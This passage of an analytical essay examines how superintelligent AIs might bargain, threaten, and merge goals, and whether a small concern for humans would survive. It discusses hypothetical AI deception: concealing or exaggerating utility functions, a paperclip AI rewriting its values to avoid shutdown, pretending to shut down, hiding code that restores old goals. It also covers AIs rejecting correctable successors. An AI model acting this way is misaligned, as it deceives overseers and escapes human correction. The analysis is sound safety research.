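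Carlsmith notes that many people feel a world with many powerful agents would be safer, and looks for reasons. A larger group is more likely to include someone who shares your values, but the question was about a group where nobody does. Competition might stop each agent from pushing its goal to the extreme, or the agents might interact in some healthier way than dividing up the universe. He finds neither idea convincing as it stands and asks readers to make the case in more detail.

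Perplexed's example provides part of that case. Without the accurate AI, none of the other four has human values, but their merged function still gives its highest score to the future that humans would choose. This works because each one's errors are omissions that the others make up for. The office-supply AIs' values have nothing in common with human values, so merging them can't recover any. AIs with small concerns for humans probably lie between these cases.

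The AIs would probably agree most about the basics. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Forethought observes that good health serves both someone who values pleasure and someone who values getting what they want. But as technology lets people design lives for one aim or the other, the two people's ideal lives grow further apart. A group of AIs with different views of human welfare might therefore put their full combined weight behind keeping people alive and healthy, but much less behind any particular idea of a good life.

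Yudkowsky and Soares would doubt even this. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* argues that partly humanlike preferences are not the same as human values with a low weight. In one example, an AI with every human value except a taste for novelty repeats the same best day forever. They call this scenario implausible because anyone who could load all the other values correctly could probably also stop the AI in time. Their more realistic example is an AI with something like curiosity and a wish to conserve nature. Observers might call it partly aligned, but it could pursue its curiosity without being conscious and preserve a version of humanity that it had edited to suit itself.

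Several AIs that want different edits might restrain one another. Suppose that each of a hundred AIs scores its own edited version of humanity at 100, the other AIs' versions at 80, and humans as they are at 90. Each edited version averages 80.2, which is less than 90, so the successor leaves humans alone. This outcome depends on the scores, which assume that the AIs want different edits. If all the AIs wanted to remove the same trait, such as people's capacity to suffer, merging would make the edit more certain.

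The best reply to Yudkowsky and Soares is that an AI could care about humans in the right way without a full list of human values, by caring that people get what they want, whatever that turns out to be. Christiano defines kindness this way. A reader of Carlsmith's post similarly suggested that values which include respect for other agents' autonomy are not fragile, because they leave the details to those agents. The reader was unsure whether an AI would keep that respect after thinking its values through.

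Yudkowsky and Soares agree that it should eventually be possible to build an AI whose goal refers to whatever humans are trying to do, so nobody would have to list every human value. But they doubt that current training methods could produce one, and they think an AI could interpret "free people getting what they want" in many ways. For example, it might put digital copies of people's minds in a simulation and leave them alone, and the first few to master the simulation might become its permanent dictators.

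If they are right about interpretation, the average at the start of this section is too high. A hundred equal AIs that each give a weight of one millionth to "human welfare" produce a combined weight of one millionth only if they mean the same thing by it. If they have a hundred incompatible interpretations and only one matches what humans would recognize as their welfare, that one has a weight of 10⁻⁸. With logarithmic main goals, this is still enough to secure 22 times the sunlight that reaches Earth. If no interpretation matches, the weight is zero, however many AIs join the merger.

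## Threats, concealment and competition before the agreement

If A cares about humans, B could threaten to kill them unless A accepts a worse deal. A might then be better off if it had never cared, or if B had never found out. A's concern also has to last until the two AIs are ready to negotiate, perhaps through a long period of competition in which it doesn't help A.

### Bargaining with threats

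In the earlier war example, the disagreement point was a forecast of what would happen if A and B fought. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, let the bargainers choose it. Each side first declares what it will do if the talks fail, and the payoffs from carrying out both threats become the disagreement point. Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, explain the simplest case, where utility is transferable, meaning that one side can hand it to the other like money. The two sides choose the plan with the largest total payoff and, as in the war example, split the gain equally. If the total is 1, A receives

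d_A + (1 − d_A − d_B)/2 = (1 + d_A − d_B)/2

When both main goals are linear, resources work like money, so the formula applies to A and B and again gives A 0.59.

*Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) gives the example of two hot-dog vendors. The beach has 200 customers and the airport has 80, and the vendors split the customers if they go to the same place. The first vendor earns $3 per customer and the second earns $1. Together they earn the most, $680, if the first takes the beach and the second takes the airport, but the second then makes only $80. The second vendor's best threat is to go to the beach too, which would leave the first with $300 and the second with $100. Since the first vendor would still be $200 ahead, it pays the second $160 to stay away and keeps $440, which is half of $680 plus half of $200.

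Kalai and Kalai note that all the major bargaining rules give this answer when side payments are possible. So if two AIs with linear goals can make binding agreements, they would have less to argue about than Tomasik's ecologists and welfarists.

Only the difference between d_A and d_B matters, so a threat is worth making if it would hurt the other side more than the side that makes it. In one of Kohlberg and Neyman's examples, two players can earn 6 between them, and without threats the first would get 1 and the second 5. But the first player can threaten a move that leaves both with nothing, which gets it an equal split of 3 each. In a variant where the first player can lose 1 by making that move, its share drops to 2.5.

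Carrying out a threat after talks fail usually hurts both sides, so the other side may not believe the threat. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem when the two sides deal with each other repeatedly. An AI that can rewrite itself could also make itself want to carry out the threat.

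### Humans as hostages

B might threaten to kill the humans if the talks fail. This lowers d_A by at most ε, so A's share falls by at most half a millionth of all resources. The same limit applies if a war was certain to kill the humans anyway, in which case the threat gains B nothing extra. If B would lose a fraction y of all resources by carrying out the threat, d_B falls too, and A loses only (ε − y)/2.

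Suppose A gives humans a weight of one millionth in its utility function. That is enough for A to leave Earth its sunlight, but it gives B little leverage from threatening humans. If B can threaten to destroy a further thousandth of all resources at A's expense, A stands to lose a thousand times as much as it would if B harmed humans. Caring about humans therefore hardly weakens A's bargaining position.

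The threat is still dangerous for humans. B gains even from half a millionth of all resources if making the threat uses few resources. If the talks then failed, B might kill people it would otherwise have had no reason to attack.

The limit of half a millionth also assumes that A considers nothing that happens to humans worse than their extinction. Suppose instead that human welfare is 1 when people are safe, 0 when they are dead, and minus a million when B keeps them alive in agony. If B threatens to torture them, d_A falls by about 1 and A's share falls from 0.59 to 0.09. Many people think some lives are worse than death, so an AI with a recognizably human concern might think so too, though perhaps it would not rate torture as low as minus a million. B could also create new people, real or simulated, to threaten them. If A cares about every person equally, there may be no clear limit to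 the number of hostages.

Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* mentions Stuart Armstrong's proposal to cut off an agent's utility function at a certain level, which limits how large a threat can be. If A counted nothing that happens to humans as worse than extinction, it could again lose no more than half a millionth to threats against them. But A would then be indifferent between humans dying and humans suffering horribly, and would agree to either in return for the same gain.

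A is also more exposed if it is weak, because the loss is a fraction of all resources, not of A's share. If A were going to get only a ten-thousandth of everything, a threat to kill the humans could make it lose half a percent of that share.

### Refusing to pay

A could refuse to give in to threats, but it would first have to decide what counts as a threat. Vladimir Slepnev, who writes on LessWrong as cousin_it, divides conflict between AIs into bargaining, which selects one of the Pareto optimal outcomes, and enforcement, which stops the parties from cheating. He thinks enforcement would be easy enough for AIs but bargaining is hard, mostly because nobody has worked out exactly how it differs from extortion.

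It can be hard to tell a threat from ordinary bargaining. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) describe two agents who must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. An agent that has altered itself to hate getting less than $80 seems close to a blackmailer, but it is hard to say exactly how it differs from an agent that asks for $50, or from a barista who won't sell a latte for less than $3.95. A LessWrong commenter made a similar objection to a bargaining rule designed to resist threats. The commenter argued that once a baker has baked a loaf, they can only hand it over or throw it away, so under the rule the customer would pay one cent and no baker could make a living.

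B might want to build on Earth and ask A for concessions in return for leaving it alone. Or B might have no use for Earth and threaten the humans only because A cares about them. The offer looks the same to A in both cases. To tell them apart, A has to know what B would have done if A had not cared about the humans.

Miller and colleagues suggest that, if A can solve this problem, it could publicly change its utility function so that giving in to blackmail would be very bad for it. Blackmailers who believed this would probably leave it alone. A would lose only a millionth if B killed the humans anyway, but the humans would die if B did not believe A or had already committed itself to the threat.

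The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which studies how to prevent catastrophic conflict between AIs, describes how two AIs could make incompatible commitments of this kind. Each might build a successor that insists on 60 percent of a disputed resource, without yet being able to check what the other has done. Baumann adds that refusing all threats makes threateners worse off, so they may punish an agent for adopting the policy by harming whatever it originally cared about.

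### Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements

A surrogate goal is an extra goal that an agent adopts so that threats will target it instead of what the agent really values. According to CLR's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Yudkowsky independently suggested something similar. Baumann published the first account in 2017. In Baumann's example, Alice fears that Bob will threaten to kill her for money. She changes her utility function so that she cares intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere, and Alice will pay as much to stop him as she would have paid for her life. If she refuses and Bob carries out his threat, he makes the sphere instead of killing her.

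A could protect humans in the same way, by adding a term to its utility function that makes the platinum sphere as bad as human extinction. B would lose no bargaining power, and A would still concede up to half a millionth, but if talks failed, B would make the sphere instead of killing humans. Baumann suggests making larger spheres worse, so that a threatener who wants to raise the stakes can threaten a bigger sphere instead of the original goal.

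The new goal has to be separate from the old one, since an agent that adopted "prevent murder" as its surrogate would still attract death threats. B must also believe that A has changed. Once A had the new goal, it would want to keep it secret, so it would be easier to announce the change beforehand. If A minds the sphere and the deaths equally, B has no reason to prefer threatening the sphere. CLR therefore describes a version in which the agent cares slightly more about the surrogate. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann adds that neither side is likely to know exactly how attractive each threat is to the other. Yudkowsky objects that the agent would want to change again, either to remove the surrogate or to protect it with another one. Baumann thinks a commitment to make no further changes might solve this.

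In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to give language models a surrogate goal of preventing money from being burned. They wrote 101 scenarios in which someone threatens, for example, to spend $100 on negative advertising, and paired each threat with a threat to burn the same amount. A model passed if it gave in to both threats equally often. Simply explaining the idea in a prompt worked poorly, and fine-tuning (further training on examples) worked best.

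A three-step method got language models to respond to threats to burn money almost exactly as they would to ordinary threats. The model first decides whether a scenario contains a threat to burn money, then rewrites it as an ordinary threat, and finally responds to the rewritten version without seeing the original. This method also changed the models' other behaviour least. In 1,216 scenarios where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it altered their choices by about 1 to 5 percent, compared with about 9 percent for fine-tuning. The models were GPT-4 and others of its generation, and they could only give in or refuse, so the experiment shows that an agent can respond this way but is weak evidence about superintelligences.

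Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that leaves no party worse off than without the change, however they would originally have bargained. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, gives the example of two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert full of oil and each delegate the decision to a commission. A country with an army can invade one without, so both commissions will raise armies. If both then demand the desert, they will fight a devastating war.

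The two parliaments can instead tell their commissions to raise no armies and to treat a clash of demands as if it were as bad as war. Each commission then faces the same choice with the same incentives, so it should make the same decision as before, but a clash no longer leads to war. Each instruction applies only if the other country gives the same one.

In CLR's version for AIs, if the talks fail, the AIs simulate the war and honour its result. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) uses a related method, in which programs that would otherwise have clashed renegotiate a better outcome for both. A simulated war between A and B would spare the humans a real one, but if B won the simulation, the humans would depend on whatever protection A had secured.

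These methods don't require the parties to agree about who would win. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) discusses the game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. If both expect to win, neither will accept an even lottery over who swerves, and both have a reason to claim they expect to win even if they don't. In the paper's solution, the players commit to a substitute game with the same strategic structure and better payoffs. In one example, a crash lowers each driver's payoff by 2 instead of 9. If the players can also make contracts with an outside party, such improvements exist for almost any game in which the players' total payoff can vary.

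However, a safe Pareto improvement is safe only for the parties to the bargain. In the desert example, the people at risk live in the countries that are bargaining, but humans would be bystanders to a bargain between A and B. Their deaths would count only as a loss of one millionth to A, so a change that killed them and gave each AI an extra thousandth of all resources would qualify as a safe Pareto improvement.

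AIs may also fail to adopt these methods. An agent that expects failed talks to do little damage may demand more, so CLR expects other parties to take part only if they can check that it won't raise its demands. CLR also worries that developers could accidentally rule out surrogate goals. For example, an AI forbidden to change its values without human approval couldn't adopt one if a war had already killed everyone who could approve.

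### Hiding or exaggerating the concern

Nash's original theory assumes that each bargainer knows the other's preferences. If B has only A's word for them, A can gain by lying.

A might hide its concern so that B has no reason to threaten the humans. A gains at most half a millionth by doing this. But if the AIs then build a successor from their declared utility functions, the successor will have no pro-human term and may let the humans die, in which case A loses a whole millionth. Hiding the concern benefits A if the AIs divide the resources and A can spend its own share on humans later, or if A can get Earth protected on some other pretext.

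A might also exaggerate how much it cares about the humans. The impatient B in the earlier example would offer A up to one 2,400th of all resources to abandon the humans, and A would accept a millionth. If A claims to care 400 times as much as it does, it can ask for 400 millionths. The humans die whether or not A exaggerates, unless A asks for too much and B refuses.

The same lie multiplies humans' value as hostages by 400. It also backfires if the AIs merge without making that trade, because the successor will act on the declared weight and may give up far more for humans than A wanted. B might likewise pretend to dislike humans so that A will make concessions to get B to leave them alone.

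If the AIs can inspect each other's utility functions, they can catch these lies, though inspection may not be practical. Even the option of inspection limits what A can hide. Miller and colleagues explain why with the example of an AI that cannot lie and must defend a castle that may be strong or weak. The AI would tell an attacker if the castle were strong, so its silence reveals that the castle is weak. Similarly, an AI with no concern for humans would gladly prove it, so if A refused inspection, B could guess that A had some concern for them.

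Inspecting B's current code does not help if B rewrote itself before the talks to dislike humans. The dislike would be real, so B would pass the check, like the agent that made itself hate getting less than $80. A would also need to inspect B's history, and might then have to decide whether a preference that B adopted in order to bargain deserves any weight. If A gives it weight, the successor will inherit a dislike of humans that neither AI started with.

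### Changing goals to win allies

Miller and colleagues describe a hypothetical paperclip-maximizing AI that reaches human-level intelligence and realizes its programmers will probably turn it off. It can't credibly promise to look after them, so it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and their wishes. Later it divides the weight equally among paperclips, its programmers and the flourishing of humanity. These changes serve its original goal, since it would make no paperclips if it were turned off. Because of them, it doesn't want to turn everybody into paperclips even once it is strong enough to do so.

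According to the paper, an AI will usually change its utility function only if it expects the change to lead to better results by its old utility function, cares how other agents will treat it, and can let them observe at least part of the change. An AI that quickly became the most powerful agent around would keep its goals because it would not need other agents to treat it well.

In the story, the change helps humans because they can turn the AI off. A needs to please B instead, so the same reasoning could hurt humans. In the war example, merging with B gains A 5% of all resources, 50,000 times what human survival is worth to it. If B refused to merge with any AI that cared about humans, A would delete the term for humans from its utility function.

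But B has little reason to insist on this. As in the earlier bargain over Earth, A would be willing to give up far more to keep humans safe than B would gain from the sunlight. B might have a stronger reason if it disliked humans, or if a simpler utility function were much easier to verify. Miller and colleagues expect many AIs to converge on utility functions that others can easily check, and a term as vague as human welfare could be hard to check.

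An AI that expects to meet other powerful agents in space also has a reason to keep its small concern for humans, or at least to act as if it had one. It may treat life on Earth well to send those agents a useful signal about its utility function. A concern for weaker beings that uses almost no resources could make the AI look like a better ally, though an AI without that concern could send the same signal.

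An AI serves its old goals best by only pretending to change them. Miller and colleagues suggest that it might hide a virus that later restores the old function. Other agents would expect this and look for evidence that is hard to fake, so the AI might have to actually delete its concern for humans.

### Competition before the merger

Miller and colleagues also consider a much harsher environment, in which many AIs with the same technology compete for resources they need to survive, any AI slightly less competitive than its neighbours dies, and the AIs do not coordinate to limit the competition. Each AI can gain an advantage by shifting weight in its utility function from its original goals to being a good ally or a frightening enemy, and the survivors end up valuing almost nothing else. Miller and colleagues think the weight on an original goal such as paperclips would probably never reach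 zero, because the AI would have protected itself with a rule that it may change its utility function only if the change leads to more paperclips.

A similar rule would not protect humans. A would judge each change by its whole original function, so a change that killed the humans but advanced its main goal by two millionths would pass. A would have no reason to add a separate rule for humans, because the trade is good by its own standards.

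A participant in a LessWrong discussion of whether AIs would be slightly nice to humans argued more generally that AIs will build other AIs with varying values, and that those best at seizing resources will multiply. Caring about humans probably doesn't help an AI do that. People still pursue many aims that do nothing to spread their genes, but they have not escaped natural selection either. AIs that learn to merge or make binding agreements could escape selection, and the values they had at that point would decide the future. Very small concerns seem the most likely to disappear, so it matters how many generations of competition come first.

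Using resources on humans would slow an AI's growth, but this alone would take a long time to eliminate the concern. If AIs descended from A used a millionth of their resources on humans in each generation, and so grew a millionth less than their rivals, they would take about 700,000 generations to fall to half their rivals' size. If they used only the fraction of the Sun's output that reaches Earth, they would take about 1.5 billion generations. Copying errors and careless redesign seem more likely to remove the concern, because selection would do almost nothing to preserve it.

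Early industrial growth is different, because if the AIs' industries double in size every month and A pauses for a month to avoid killing people, its industry ends up half the size of a rival's that didn't pause. A commenter in the same discussion noted that humans also take up the largest share of an AI's resources at the start, when the AI is smallest. If A cared enough to pause, it might therefore have little power left by the time it could negotiate. It would not pause at all if it gave humans only a millionth of the weight in its utility function.

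The first participant allowed for two exceptions. One AI might get so far ahead that it had no serious competition. Or AIs that care about the distant future almost as much as the present could do whatever gains the most resources, and act on their other values only after making secure agreements with the other AIs. During the competition, such an AI would behave exactly like one with no concern for humans, so selection would not favor either one.

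By being patient, A would keep the term in its utility function, but the humans could die in the years when it was behaving like its rivals. If A's concern is for the people who already exist, it would have to do something for them during the competition. The option that takes the fewest resources might again be to store brain scans until A could spare enough to bring people back.

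## How the weights can shift after the merger

If A's concern for humans survives the negotiations, it enters the successor's utility function with the rest of A's values, and the weight on those values may change after the merger. Fixed weights suit AIs with the same beliefs. If A and B disagree about how likely each outcome is, both may prefer a successor whose weights change as it learns which of them was right. The weight on A's concern for humans would then rise or fall with the weight on A's other values.

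### Averaging the beliefs

The simplest way to merge two AIs with different beliefs is to average their beliefs as well as their utility functions, as Dai first suggested. Dai (2008) later showed, in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, that AIs might reject such a merger. Suppose two AIs find an alien safe with a combination lock, and trying a combination costs $1. Each AI values the contents at 3 and the best other use of the dollar at 2. Each is 90 percent sure that it knows the combination, but they have different combinations in mind.

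If the AIs stay separate, each tries its own guess, which is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 to it. If they merge and average their beliefs, the successor gives each guess a 45 percent chance. Trying one is worth only 1.35, so the successor leaves the safe shut. Both AIs can foresee this, so they refuse to merge. Dai concluded that AIs might agree to merge only into something irrational under standard decision theory.

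### Critch's theorem

Critch worked out what a successor has to do to be Pareto optimal for parents with different beliefs. The theorem assumes that the parents know each other's beliefs and have already taken them into account. At each step, the successor chooses the action that maximizes

λ · P_A · E_A[U_A] + (1 − λ) · P_B · E_B[U_B]

P_A is the probability that A's original beliefs assigned to everything the successor has observed so far, given the actions it took. E_A[U_A] is A's expected utility under those beliefs, updated on the same observations. P_B and E_B[U_B] are the same quantities for B.

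The successor evaluates A's goal using A's beliefs and B's goal using B's beliefs, whereas Dai's averaging separates beliefs from goals. The successor also multiplies each parent's weight by how well that parent predicted what happened.

The proof uses an imaginary coin that lands heads with probability λ. If it lands heads, the world works as A believes and A's goal is the right one to pursue. If it lands tails, the same is true of B. An agent that couldn't see the coin would treat each observation as evidence about how the coin landed, so evidence for A's beliefs would also lead it to give A's goal more weight. Critch shows that the Pareto optimal policies are exactly the ones that would be best for such an agent.

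This solves the problem of the safe. A expects a dollar spent on its own guess to be worth 2.7 to it, and B expects the same of its own guess. The successor can try both, so both AIs have a reason to merge.

In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will either split a cake between them or give all of it to one of them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90 percent sure it will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90 percent sure it will look green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this plan.

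No fixed weights produce this plan. If Alice's weight is r, giving her the whole cake scores 30r, splitting it scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − r). The robot splits the cake if r is between one third and two thirds. Below one third it always gives the cake to Bob, and above two thirds it always gives it to Alice. At one third, splitting the cake and giving it to Bob score the same, so the robot could choose between them based on the colour. But Alice would never get more than half, so she could not expect more than 20.

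Under Critch's rule, the robot can start with equal weights. If the cake looks red, Alice's weight rises to 0.9, and giving her the whole cake scores 27, while splitting it scores 20. The plan is in effect a bet on the colour. If the owners could still make a bet that both would like, the robot's policy is not Pareto optimal.

Whatever the colour, either Alice or Bob gets 30 and the other gets nothing, so they can't both be right to expect 27. Someone who thought the two colours equally likely would expect only 15 for each. Alice and Bob accept the risk because each is confident of winning. Humans who depend on A are like a child whom Alice feeds from her share. They lose if A loses, whether or not they shared its confidence.

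### A robot on a frozen lake

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a simple agent of this kind. It moved around FrozenLake, a small grid world for testing learning algorithms. One owner wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed its moves always succeeded. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed the ice was slippery, giving each move a 20 percent chance of taking it to the wrong square.

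In a world without slipping, the agent first headed for goal 2, but after eight successful moves in a row it turned and went to goal 1. The owner who expected slipping had put the probability of those eight successes at about 17 percent, so the odds had moved about sixfold towards the other owner. In a slippery world, the agent slipped on its first move. The owner who believed in perfect control had given a slip zero probability, so that owner's weight fell to zero at once, and the agent went to goal 2.

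Desai and colleagues also estimated the losing owner's expectations at each step, using 100 simulated runs from each position. In the world without slipping, the losing owner stayed optimistic until the agent turned, and then the owner's expectations fell sharply. In the slippery world, the losing owner saw immediately that the agent would never reach goal 1. The researchers worried that an owner in this situation might be tempted to end the cooperation.

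The experiment illustrates the theorem but doesn't test it independently, because the researchers designed the agent to follow the theorem's rule. Critch and Russell note that a contract of this kind helps only if the parties remain willing to uphold it after the bets are settled. A merger is different, because an AI that has handed all its assets to a successor can't back out. If A loses its bets, it can't withdraw its share and use it to protect humans.

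### Four surprises

Suppose A and B merge with equal weights but disagree about something unrelated to humans, such as how common a certain kind of star is. Each time the successor checks, it sees something that B's beliefs gave a 90 percent chance and A's gave 10 percent. Each such observation multiplies the odds against A by nine.

If the main goals are linear and the concern for humans saturates, the successor leaves Earth its sunlight as long as B's weight is less than about 2,200 times A's. The table shows the results for this case and for the case where all three parts of the merged function are logarithmic.

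| Surprises | B's weight to A's | Saturating concern | Logarithmic concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | Earth keeps its sunlight | 1,100 times Earth's sunlight |
| 1 | 9 to 1 | Earth keeps its sunlight | 220 times |
| 2 | 81 to 1 | Earth keeps its sunlight | 27 times |
| 3 | 729 to 1 | Earth keeps its sunlight | 3 times |
| 4 | 6,561 to 1 | Nothing | A third |

In the saturating case, A's main goal loses everything after a single surprise, while humans are safe until the fourth. In the logarithmic case, humans lose more gradually. After ten surprises, they would have about 110 gigawatts, much less than the 800 gigawatts that eight billion human bodies run on.

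Even small surprises can use up the margin of 2,200. If every observation favoured B's beliefs by just 1 percent, about 770 observations would be enough, and a superintelligence would make that many very quickly.

A would still agree to these terms, because it expects to win. By A's own beliefs, B has only a 1 in 6,561 chance of ever getting four surprises ahead. Whatever the AIs disagree about, a standard result in probability implies that A must think the odds have at most a 1 in 2,200 chance of ever moving against it by a factor of 2,200. But if B's beliefs are correct, B gets four surprises ahead after five observations on average.

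Caring about humans doesn't make an AI a worse forecaster, so A is as likely to win these bets as to lose them. Humans can gain from A winning only if A starts out too weak to protect them, because they are already safe if it starts with equal weight. If λ is 0.0001, humans get nothing under fixed weights, but a single observation that favoured A's beliefs by 9 to 1 would reduce the odds against A from 9,999 to 1 to 1,111 to 1, and the successor would spare them.

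This risk would exist even without the merger, because two separate AIs with linear goals would want to make the same bets with each other, and A could lose the resources it would have used for humans.

### Would the AIs keep disagreeing?

Two superintelligences might not disagree for long. In a podcast interview, Filan (2020) asked Critch about game theorist Robert Aumann's agreement theorem. Under this theorem, two ideal reasoners can't disagree if they have the same prior beliefs and their current opinions are common knowledge, meaning that each knows both opinions, knows that the other knows them, and so on.

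Critch thought people rarely meet either condition. They start with different genes and cultures, and they often can't be sure they mean the same thing by their words. For example, two people might discuss at length whether a lack of privacy would distress people and still disagree about what counts as distress.

AIs that can share their data and inspect each other's code should find it much easier to reach common knowledge. Critch's theorem assumes they have reached it, so the only disagreements left to bet on come from different priors. AIs trained differently by different developers might well have different priors. As Critch also pointed out, no physical agent can be an ideal reasoner, since that would take infinite computation, and real agents can change their beliefs just by thinking for longer, which the theorem doesn't cover.

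Different priors are much less dangerous if A gives B's picture of the world even a small chance of being right. If that chance starts at 1 percent, A must give any series of observations at least 1 percent of the probability that B gives it, so the odds can never move against A by more than a factor of 100. With equal starting weights, humans would be safe however many bets A lost. The four surprises can happen only if A learns almost nothing from the first three, which would be strange for a superintelligence.

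To keep humans safe permanently, A therefore only has to give B's picture about a 1 in 2,200 chance of being right. This minimum is higher if A is weaker. If λ is 0.01, the odds start at 99 to 1 against A, so A has to give B's picture at least a 4.5 percent chance.

A might also accept a lower weight in exchange for B's information before the merger, a kind of trade Critch suggests. If this brought their beliefs together, humans could benefit even if A gave up much of its weight. Reducing λ from one half to one tenth would use up as much of the margin as a single surprise, but later events would no longer shift the weights.

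### A fixed clause

The successor could also provide for humans at the start, before A has lost any bets. This works well for sacrifices that can't be undone, such as a delay to early industrial growth. It works less well for the gap in the Dyson sphere, which the successor could close at any time.

As the successor expands, sunlight becomes a smaller share of what it owns. If ε compares human welfare with the whole reachable universe, and giving humans a star uses one part in 10²⁰ of all resources, the margin is 10¹⁴. This is 45 billion times the earlier margin, but each surprise divides it by nine, so it lasts only until the fifteenth.

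Another option is a clause that requires the successor to leave Earth its sunlight whatever happens to the weights. Suppose the successor makes four observations and then decides. Without the clause, it takes the sunlight only if all four favour B. A thinks this has a 1 in 10,000 chance, so the clause is worth 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁰ of all resources to A. B thinks it has a 66 percent chance, so B expects to lose about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ of all resources because of the clause. Both would expect to be better off if B gave A some resources in exchange for dropping the clause, so a merger that includes it is not Pareto optimal. The loss is only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of all resources, which is less than half of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

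A clause is also less flexible than a weight. If sparing Earth took a thousandth of all resources, the clause would still require it, although A would give up no more than about a millionth. The AIs could avoid this by fixing the weight of the pro-human term at half a millionth and letting only the weights of the main goals change. A unit of resources spent on humans would then always add about 1,100 to the merged function, while a unit spent on either main goal would add at most 1. Humans would be safe however many bets A lost, unless sparing them required more than about half a millionth of all resources.

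Critch said in an interview that his theorem is not a recommendation and that many bad outcomes could follow from the rule it describes. A party with inaccurate beliefs would keep losing small bets until it had almost no influence, and it might not have joined if it had known this would happen. He thought fairness should limit how far a joint system can shift influence this way, but he didn't yet know how to strike the balance.

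But A expects to win its bets, so a clause is worth very little to it, and the AIs might leave the clause out if it made the successor even slightly harder to design or check.

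## Whether AI systems could merge their goals this way

The calculations so far assume that A and B can read each other's goals, combine them into one function and check that a successor will follow it. Nobody has built AI systems that can do this, and people who expect far more capable AIs disagree about whether those AIs could. If merging is impossible, what happens to humans depends on what the AIs do instead, such as fighting or dividing resources by treaty.

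### Building the successor

A LessWrong discussion produced a four-step procedure for merging. The two AIs bargain over the design of a joint AI, using any means of communication. They build it where both can watch, gradually transfer their resources to it, and then shut down. Neither AI has to prove that it is trustworthy, because they can arrange the process so that any deviation helps the other side. For instance, an AI that stopped halfway through the transfer would face a joint AI that already held half of their combined resources.

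Critics in the same discussion pointed out that the last step fails if one AI only pretends to shut down. They also raised the case where A has a secret weapon. A would want a larger share for it, but telling B would give B a chance to prepare a defence. The procedure's defender suggested that B could promise A a larger share in advance, if A's claim turned out to be true, and build the promise into a successor while A watched. But A could only trust the promise after reading the successor's code, which might reveal B's secrets. The AIs would then need a neutral arbiter with control over all the relevant resources before they could start to bargain, and creating that arbiter would already be most of the work of merging. An AI that thought its secret was decisive might prefer to fight rather than merge.

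If A wants to protect humans, checking the successor is harder for A than for B. A test that detects errors of 1 percent would stop either AI from cheating much on the main goals, but it would not reveal that the pro-human term was missing, because that term has a weight of only half a millionth in an equal merger. A would have to check for the term specifically.

### What there is to combine

One objection is that advanced AIs may have no explicit utility functions. Even an AI that acts as if it maximizes one may have it spread through a neural network in a form nobody can write down. Another critic compared AIs reading each other's source code to humans trying to cooperate by looking at each other's MRI scans.

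Dai replied that the AIs could merge without writing their utility functions down. They could isolate the parts of their networks that evaluate outcomes and have a successor maximize a weighted average of the two outputs, though they would probably still have to look inside the networks to set the weights. If some AIs' evaluating parts were too entangled with the rest of the network to isolate, Dai expected AIs with separable parts to be nearly as intelligent and to outcompete them by merging.

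Averaging the networks' outputs would carry A's whole idea of human welfare into the successor, which would help humans by giving B less opportunity to loosen the definition. But the successor would inherit only what the evaluating part contained. If A spared humans because training had given it a reluctance to kill, and that reluctance worked somewhere else in the network, the successor would not inherit it. Another commenter thought that AIs with simple values would find merging easier, so a concern as complicated as human welfare may be harder to preserve.

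In a long response to *AI 2027* on LessWrong, Gatlen gives a 90 percent chance that a superintelligence would need more than a year to extract and transplant its own values with over 99 percent accuracy. Gatlen says this figure is an intuition. An error of 1 percent is 10,000 times the weight that A gives human welfare, so a transplant accurate enough for A's main goals could easily lose its concern for humans.

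### AIs that need no law

In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), Dai asked what would follow if AIs could merge. The economist Robin Hanson had compared humans in a world of far more capable robots to people choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills, so they mostly want a country that respects their property. If the robots kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected humans, humans could live comfortably on their savings. Hanson therefore wanted to preserve today's legal institutions into the age of AI.

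Dai answered that AIs able to merge would have no reason to use laws among themselves, let alone the same laws that protect humans. Under Hanson's system, even B might leave humans alone, since an AI that ignored their property rights would weaken the rules protecting its own. After a merger, there would be only one AI owner, which would not need those rules to protect its property from other AIs. Humans could then rely only on the weight of A's concern for them, λε.

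Dai also thought that merging would be a problem for AIs that stay open to human correction. Suppose A lets humans shut it down or change how it works and requires the same of any successor, but B does not. B will refuse a correctable successor because humans could switch off B's goals along with A's, and A can't accept any other kind without giving up its requirement. Safety researchers who want a correctable AI to stay competitive would therefore have to find another way for it to make agreements. This matters for the running example because an AI that its makers had kept correctable seems more likely than most to care about humans, and it would be left out of the merger.

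Some people doubt that AIs would cooperate easily. A program that breaks an agreement can copy itself somewhere else, which makes it harder to catch than a person, who has only one body. AIs may also vary more than humans in their goals and ways of thinking, which would make it harder for them to predict each other. Copies or close relatives of the same AI might cooperate more easily, though one sceptic thought it would be hard to cooperate even with a near-copy of oneself.

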